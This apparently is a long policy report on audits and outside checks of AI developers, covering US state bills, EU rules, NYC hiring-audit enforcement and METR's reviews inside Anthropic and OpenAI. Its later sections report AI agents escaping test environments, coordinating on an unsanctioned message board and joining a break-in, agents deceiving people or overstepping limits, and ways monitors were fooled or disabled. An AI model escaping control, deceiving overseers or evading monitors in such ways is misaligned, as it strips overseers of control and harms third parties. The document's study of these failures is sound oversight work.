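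Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers come close to the arrangement that looked most promising in other industries, since the developer neither chooses nor pays the experts. But evaluation is optional, and the Commission might never evaluate the models of a developer that produces tidy documents and has no public accidents.

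These rules are separate from the EU's conformity assessments for high-risk systems, which depend on a system's purpose. Vietnam also regulates AI systems by risk. Its AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

| Law or code | Who is checked | By whom | Against what | How often | What is published | After a bad finding |
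|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can sue over the underlying breach |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside auditor required | The Acts and the developer's own framework | No audit schedule | Frameworks and transparency reports, but no audit report | The attorney general can sue over a breach |
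| California SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | A designated IVO | Criteria agreed for that audit | Whenever the client wants | No duty to publish results | No automatic consequence |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Evaluators the developer appoints | The model's systemic risks | With new models, subject to exceptions | Summaries where necessary | The developer must take the result into account |
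| EU AI Act, Commission's powers | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission or its experts | The Act | When the Commission sees a need | No fixed duty to publish an evaluation | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines |

### Proposals in California and Congress

California may soon fill the gap in its own system. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its co-sponsors are two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). According to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), the bill would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend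 the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models as well as their release.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read AB 1 and strongly endorses it in *RTFB*, but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been from the start. He calls SB 27, another bill from the same day, a lot more aggressive. SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research and could cap how fast their models improve. AB 1's compulsory auditors look moderate by comparison, which may help it pass. But AB 1 is still only a bill, and the California legislature can cut back an auditing bill a lot, as it did with SB 813.

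Congress could override state audit laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would set up a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed in that form, courts might have to decide whether a law about audits "specifically regulates" model development, and Illinois's audit duty could be blocked before or soon after the first report. A strong federal audit duty could make up for that loss and would cover developers in every state, but the public would be left with less than Illinois has already promised if the federal duty were weak.

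The Illinois Act allows the state to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if the federal document requires independent audits and incident reports that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules and then broke them would also break the Illinois Act.

Under their agreement with the White House, the companies would hire safety auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires them to. But a company that withdraws from an agreement hasn't necessarily broken a law.

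### Are the audits worth the trouble?

Cooley says an audit can reveal weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit, and that it gives regulators, customers and investors more reason to trust the developer. For the public, the main advantage is that somebody outside the company gets to see the records.

Cost is a weak objection to audits of the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company above the threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and the largest a much smaller share. Skilled evaluators' time is scarcer than money. If the few people who can test a model for dangerous abilities spend their time checking the dates on committee minutes, other safety work could suffer. Accountants could do much of that checking instead.

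Law firms disagree about duplication. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of California and New York, and sees a common model emerging. On audits, Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more accurate for now, because developers can't face duplicate state audits when California and New York require none. AB 1 could change that. SB 813 at least directs California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which would be a sensible rule for every state to adopt.

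Audit reports could also be used against the companies that commission them. Cooley warns that they may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policies and practice. Exposing those gaps is arguably the purpose of an audit, but Cooley also advises reviewing the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. If companies send their most candid internal reviews through lawyers, the auditor may never see them. The Illinois Act doesn't say how its access rule applies to privileged documents, and that could matter more than the size of the fines.

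Critics of audits worry that a passed audit will shield a company when its model hurts somebody. Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law, but this is not conclusive, and the injured person can still win.

There is a case for this, because developers have more reason to volunteer for an audit they can mention in court, and ignoring a careful audit would be unfair to a developer that acted on its findings. But the wording worries me a little, because it makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant without mentioning what the auditor examined or concluded. A jury could hear that a designated organisation had audited the company and not realise that it had looked only at the company's paperwork. The other side's lawyers would have to explain how limited the audit was, which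 would be much easier if SB 813 made IVOs publish their findings.

Illinois gives no such weight to an audit. But it excuses misleading statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a developer could cite a favourable audit to show that it had good reason to believe what it said. That seems fair as long as the developer gave the auditor everything relevant.

### California's suit against OpenAI

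California has meanwhile gone to court over an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. Bonta sued on 16 November.

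The suit rests on older and much broader laws than SB 53. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its civil code. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the same two grounds. The state didn't need an AI statute to start the case, though lawyers can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over breaches of other laws because it covers unlawful business practices in general.

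Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it takes the problem seriously. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

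A lawsuit can do things that an Illinois audit can't. The court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas the Illinois Act provides only for civil penalties. The state also didn't have to show that the attack met a narrow definition of catastrophe. Under the Illinois definition, a break-in that caused no deaths and less than $1 billion in damage might not be part of the framework's main subject, unless it revealed a risk of something much worse.

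But the suit came four months after the attack, and the state says it still lacks basic facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An auditor with a contract and a right to the records could have asked for them before the suit, when OpenAI had less reason to treat each document as evidence against it.

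An audit might have prevented the attack if the auditor had compared OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring with its actual logs and found a mismatch, and if OpenAI had then fixed the problem. An auditor who read only the policies would have confirmed only that they existed. The Illinois Act requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, so an auditor there would at least have a reason to ask about test environments.

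According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state could investigate because the victim had noticed the attack and spoken up. If the agents had broken into a company with worse security staff, there might have been no investigation, and a yearly audit would have been one of the few ways left for an outsider to find out.

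## What have outside checks of AI found so far?

New York City has the longest record of compulsory outside checks on AI. It has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test each tool every year. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

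The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. *Null Compliance* objects to the name "bias audit" because the audit measures only this kind of gap, and only by race and gender, so a tool that rejected everyone over fifty could still get perfect ratios.

Local Law 144 requires an employer to have the audit done and publish it, but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool advanced women half as often as men would comply by posting 0.5 on its website, though a rejected applicant might use that figure in a discrimination claim. The auditor therefore doesn't test whether the employer obeys discrimination law.

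### Employers decide whether the law covers them

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers from a job applicant's point of view. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Some of the 95% of employers may have been complying with the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on the study, says this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), from the state's society of accountants, NYSSCPA. An earlier version of the city's rule would have covered most automated hiring tools. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, says many employers now argue that their tool falls outside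 the law because it doesn't entirely replace human judgement.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool. It may also have decided that its tool is exempt because a recruiter glances at the results, or it may be ignoring the law. Neither applicants nor the students in the study could tell these employers apart. The study's title refers to this problem, that a missing audit proves neither compliance nor non-compliance.

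The published audits may also be unrepresentative. An employer that gets an unfavourable ratio has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An average across those reports would be weak evidence about the tools whose results nobody published.

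Fines are also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The fine for a first violation is probably less than the price of an audit.

### Auditing the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. It covered the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

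The word "potential" matters because the state auditors also had to work with a law that lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. But the gap is too wide to blame entirely on the law's wording. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

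Complaints were bound to be a weak way to enforce this law. The Comptroller's newsletter (reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025) notes that applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, so they have no reason to look for an audit and can hardly complain about one. The department had particular trouble with the employers it most needed to find, those who neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

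The audit made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting says the department committed to adopting most of them. More proactive enforcement should help, but employers would keep their discretion. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools and to give a reason for any exemption it claims. A false declaration would be much easier to investigate than a missing web page. From December 2027, providers under the EU's AI Act will face a similar requirement when they decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk.

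### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU has tried compulsory audits of much broader duties. Its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, regulates online platforms rather than AI as such, but it covers the algorithms that platforms use to recommend posts and remove illegal ones. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and with any voluntary codes of conduct it has signed under the Act.

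Platforms choose their own auditors, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. Most platforms hired a Big Four accounting firm for the first round of audits, which they published in late 2024, while X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting. A few months earlier, Terzis and colleagues had warned that the habits of traditional auditors could erode important parts of the law. They also feared that subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken more ambitious ways of auditing algorithms.

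Under the Act, an auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed to keep one register up to date can get the same opinion as one that ignored half the Act. The number of negative opinions is therefore a poor measure of how well platforms comply, and the conclusions on each duty are more informative. When an opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to set out what it will do and justify any recommendation it rejects.

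Some duties are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements by searching the archive. But the Act also requires platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risk" from their services, including risks to fundamental rights and to democratic processes. Terzis and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify a method for these assessments, which leaves companies a lot of flexibility. An auditor can confirm that the platform wrote an assessment and that it discusses the recommendation algorithm. To judge whether the platform was diligent, however, the auditor needs a benchmark, and the easiest one to use is the platform's own account of good practice.

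The European Commission enforces the Act against these platforms, and its findings suggest that vague duties are also hard for regulators to apply. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned three fairly specific duties and not the general duty to assess systemic risk. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users, that its advertisement archive was inadequate, and that it had not given researchers proper access to public data.

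The yearly auditor has to examine those same three duties and reports within months, whereas the Commission took two years from opening its case against X to fining it. But the auditor can't impose a fine. The two checks could work well together if the Commission treated each auditor's negative conclusion as a lead, though a platform that expects this has another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

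### Four developers let METR test their internal models

Nobody has yet published a legally required audit of a frontier developer. The most thorough outside checks have been voluntary, and METR, the evaluation group that also ran the trials with programmers, did many of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

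METR carried out a risk audit. It examined whether the agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It did not test compliance with a law or a company's promise.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how staff used them. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

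The investigation had three parts, which METR called means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises them:

- For means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement.
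- For motive, it collected incidents, including some that companies had reported only in private. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.
- For opportunity, it studied whether the companies' monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaved.

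METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The test of Anthropic's monitoring produced evidence that METR could hardly have got from outside the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

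The result is less alarming than it sounds because current models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, and the monitors can read that reasoning. Nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, however, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read them.

The exercise covered only some of the monitoring systems at one of the four companies. METR also noted that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. An investigator would need those records, among others, to find agents running without permission.

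In July, two months after METR's report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits METR's finding that agents overstep their limits on hard tasks, though it differed slightly from what METR had described because one of its main aims was to learn how the test scored the agents. The report obliged no one to act and didn't prevent the attack.

OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But Charnock and colleagues list serious gaps in the investigators' access. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that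 were often unreliable.

### Anthropic's reports on its own risks

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, step by step, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed sections of two of these reports, and it had much more access for one than for the other.

In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), which saw some non-public material, agreed with the conclusion in May but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR had good reason to distrust such a survey, since the programmers in its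 own first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic's next report, in August, also covered misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on goals that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument through a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but this isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

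In October, METR examined whether this argument supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. They ran no tests of their own.

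Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

An experiment at Anthropic partly supports that last doubt. The company had a model, called Hacker-Opus, that pursued rewards in ways its developers didn't want. Charnock and colleagues report that the model had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment.

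Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review assessed whether Anthropic had good enough evidence for a claim about safety. It didn't test compliance with a law or a promise either. The quality of the evidence could matter under a law such as Illinois's, which bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but METR did not accuse Anthropic of making such a statement, and a company can be right about a risk even when its evidence is weak.

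The terms of the review were not ideal, because Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if every reviewer worked on those terms, the public would see only the reviews that companies were willing to release.

### More access, more redactions

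Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In October the company announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, as Akinai (2026) explains in a Japanese news report.

METR published two results of a high-access assessment of AI research on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, now for the models of 15 July. But it found it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Of the METR checks described here, this one came closest to testing a company against its own policy. Anthropic had updated the threshold in its August report, after METR's first review.

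The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that this access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

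Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to weigh it. Another evaluator might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outside evaluators can't see it.

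Lilian Edwards, a law professor, had predicted something like this in September. Krywko quotes her as saying redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Edwards and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also worry about evaluators who work at the company every day. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. METR also depends on developers for access to models and for tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use.

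None of this proves that METR has been too lenient. Its reviews contain criticism that companies would rather not publish, and a captured evaluator would probably not have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and far from adequate in October. Leniency is more of a worry after several years, or with an evaluator that has less of a reputation to protect.

### What outsiders added

Preparing material for outside reviewers sometimes brings out facts a developer had missed. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from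 January.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It deserves credit for reporting its own mistake. But it had been looking for such incidents, with every reason to be thorough, and still missed one until it had to prepare its records for someone else.

The outside checks changed developers' behaviour less than the incidents did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. The chief executives of both companies also committed to letting evaluators work inside the companies, and Anthropic's commitment is ongoing. METR's work probably made these commitments easier by showing that the arrangement was feasible. It is hard to say more about the checks' effect because nobody has compared developers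 that had them with similar ones that didn't, as the researchers in Gujarat did with polluting plants.

Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. METR's reviews partly support her view. New York's auditors had a ratio to calculate, but METR's reviewers could give only a best guess on the largest question, whether Anthropic's models were dangerously misaligned.

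METR's findings also apply only to the companies that let it in. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for having evaluators inside AI companies, but that isn't the same as letting them in. METR's findings at Anthropic are very little help in judging either company's models.

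## How long does a finding hold when the AI system keeps changing?

A finding about the past doesn't expire. If an auditor shows that a developer tested all four of last year's models before releasing them, that will still be true in ten years. An old finding is less reliable when people use it to judge the present, as a hospital does if it buys this month's model because an auditor approved of last spring's. Illinois's yearly audits mostly examine what a developer did, whereas a certificate has to hold for the future, because buyers rely on it until it expires.

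### What can change after a check

| What changes | Example | Finding it can undo | Finding that probably survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training makes the model better at chemistry | What the model can do and how often it refuses | The safety committee has the power to stop a release |
| Instructions | The developer rewrites the text that the model receives before every conversation | How the product answers its users | What the model can do with its safeguards off |
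| Connected tools | A model that could only write text gets a web browser and a payment account | How much harm it could do | Its scores on written tests |
| Safety filters | The developer loosens a filter that kept blocking chemistry students | The share of dangerous requests it blocks | What the model behind the filter knows |
| Uses inside the company | Staff let a coding model start training runs | The monitoring covers all risky work | How the public product behaves |
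| Staff and procedures | The head of safety leaves and nobody inherits the veto | Somebody can stop a release | Test results for models already on sale |

Even a tiny change can invalidate a finding. Charnock and colleagues report that, in METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, changing a single setting made the system mislabel an AI agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. An auditor's approval of that monitoring could have been out of date within a day, even if the model itself had not changed.

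Findings also go out of date when developers fix the problems. METR discovered that Anthropic's monitors missed the activity of subagents, which an AI agent launches to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

Findings about procedures usually outlast findings about a model, since a company can release several models under one set of rules. But a procedure can stop working even if nobody changes it. For example, some monitors work by reading a model's written reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, so a company could follow the same monitoring procedure for both models and catch much less with Astra.

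### One audit a year

Suppose a developer releases a new version every 60 days and is audited once a year. If the auditor tests a single version and reports on the day that version is released, the finding describes the newest version for 60 days of the year, or about 16%. If the report arrives 30 days after the release, the share drops to about 8%. Some customers keep using an old version after a new one comes out, so the finding remains useful to them for longer.

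A finding may also still hold after a release. If each release has an independent 10% chance of invalidating it, the finding has a 53% chance of holding through six releases, roughly a year's worth (0.9⁶). If the chance per release is only 2%, as it might be for a finding about who can veto a release, it has an 89% chance of holding that long. The 10% and 2% are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how often AI audit findings stop holding.

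Sixty days is fairly close to Anthropic's recent release pace. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. One interval doesn't establish an average. Anthropic also sells other lines of models, so its products as a whole change more often.

The Mythos 5.1 evaluation also shows the limits of a quick check. METR had only ten business days to test the model and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR called the result preliminary.

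More thorough work has taken longer to reach the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a period that ended on 16 March and came out on 19 May, 64 days later. METR's finding that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Mythos 5.1 had then been on the market for about two months. If a developer replaced its models every 60 days, both findings would have described models that it had already replaced.

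Publishing assessments more often only partly solves the problem. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March and published at least five more assessments covering Anthropic by early November. That is about one for every release in the 60-day example, but each addressed only some of the risks.

Audit findings go out of date sooner when AI progress speeds up. In its November assessment, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the central estimate is right, a yearly audit now has to cover about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in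 two years.

Standards change far more slowly than AI systems. The European Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, and the first harmonised one, EN 18286, took legal effect in October 2026. A developer that released a new version every 60 days would have released about twenty in that time. EN 18286 can still be useful because it covers quality management, which changes slowly. A standard that set detailed tests for a particular kind of model could be obsolete by the time it was published.

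### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that has already passed through a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the system was assessed for.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can retrain it every month without making a "substantial modification", if its original documents say that it will and describe how the results may change. Replacing the underlying language model with another supplier's would probably be a substantial modification if the company hadn't planned for it and the new model made different mistakes. Turning the software into a tool for deciding whom to dismiss would also be one, because it would change the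 software's purpose. A customer that makes a substantial modification on its own takes on the provider's legal duties.

The test is sensible because trivial changes, such as moving a button, don't need a new assessment. But the provider usually applies the test itself, and it saves money whenever it decides that a change is minor. A provider that began selling its software before the high-risk rules apply has another reason to call a change minor, because a significant change in design would end the exemption for older products. National authorities can disagree only if they learn about the change.

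Small changes can also add up. If twelve monthly updates each cut accuracy by half a percentage point, no single update looks substantial, but the software is six points less accurate by the end of the year. The provider should therefore compare each update with the version it last assessed, not just with the previous month's version.

General-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessment to repeat. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to update a model's risk report when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must normally do this at least every six months. A developer on the 60-day schedule would make three releases in that time, though a new model generally needs its own report.

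The Commission has a separate rule of thumb for companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether old findings still hold, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals.

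### Approving changes in advance

Under American medical-device law, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean a fresh application for every update. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer make certain changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

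Suppose a company makes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make. It wants to retrain the software on images from three new makes of scanner. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific.
2. It writes a protocol for making them, which covers the data it will collect, how it will retrain and test the software, and how it will send out the update. The protocol also sets pass marks. In this example, the new version must find at least 92% of bleeds in 2,000 scans that the company has never used for training, without raising more false alarms than the old one.
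3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device itself and can ask for changes before it authorises both.
5. When the company retrains the software, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application, keeping records and telling users what has changed. If it fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release it.
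6. If the company wants to do something outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, it generally has to apply again.

The FDA has in effect approved both the product and a procedure for changing it. An inspector can later ask for the test records and check whether the company followed that procedure, which is much easier than determining whether a later version is safe.

This works because the software has one job and doctors can establish whether a scan shows a bleed. The developer of a general-purpose model couldn't complete the first step honestly, since developers often don't know what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. The developer would also struggle to set pass marks, because people use the model for thousands of things.

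Higher scores are nearly always an improvement for a device that detects bleeding, but a jump in a general-purpose model's knowledge of biology may be a reason to stop its release. A plan for such a model would need upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as lower limits on performance, and there is little agreement about either.

The method could still work for parts of a general-purpose system. A developer might get advance approval to update its safety filter every week, provided each new filter blocks at least 495 of 500 dangerous test requests and someone outside the company regularly replaces those requests. New instructions and minor fixes could go through the same way, which would leave auditors more time for new models.

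### Triggers, monitors and automated checks

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitors would watch things that can change daily, such as a product's settings. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it depends on, and would be downgraded automatically after a material change, pending review.

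Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system's abilities should require a new certificate. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates.

Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessing a finding, such as a major gain in capability, new tools, looser permissions for agents, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. Most of these are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them. A serious incident is harder to hide, but by then the harm may have happened. Developers could at least automatically send auditors a record of every new version and change of permissions, so that nobody has to decide which changes to report.

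METR has already used a simple trigger for updating a review. Anthropic was about to revise its February risk report when METR reviewed it, so METR published both its original review and an updated one. METR promised a further update if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. This was manageable for one document but would be much harder for a product that changes every week.

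Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on the developer to report a change. An auditor could send 500 new dangerous requests to a product every night and raise an alarm if it blocked fewer than 495, or 99%. But a filter that blocks 99.2% of such requests on average would still set off the alarm by chance about one night in five. The auditor could reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad nights in a row, but would then take longer to notice a real failure. The test would also miss any danger that the 500 requests didn't cover, and a developer or model that recognised the auditor's requests might treat them differently.

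High coverage figures can mislead too. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, but that fraction included some of the most dangerous work. The monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

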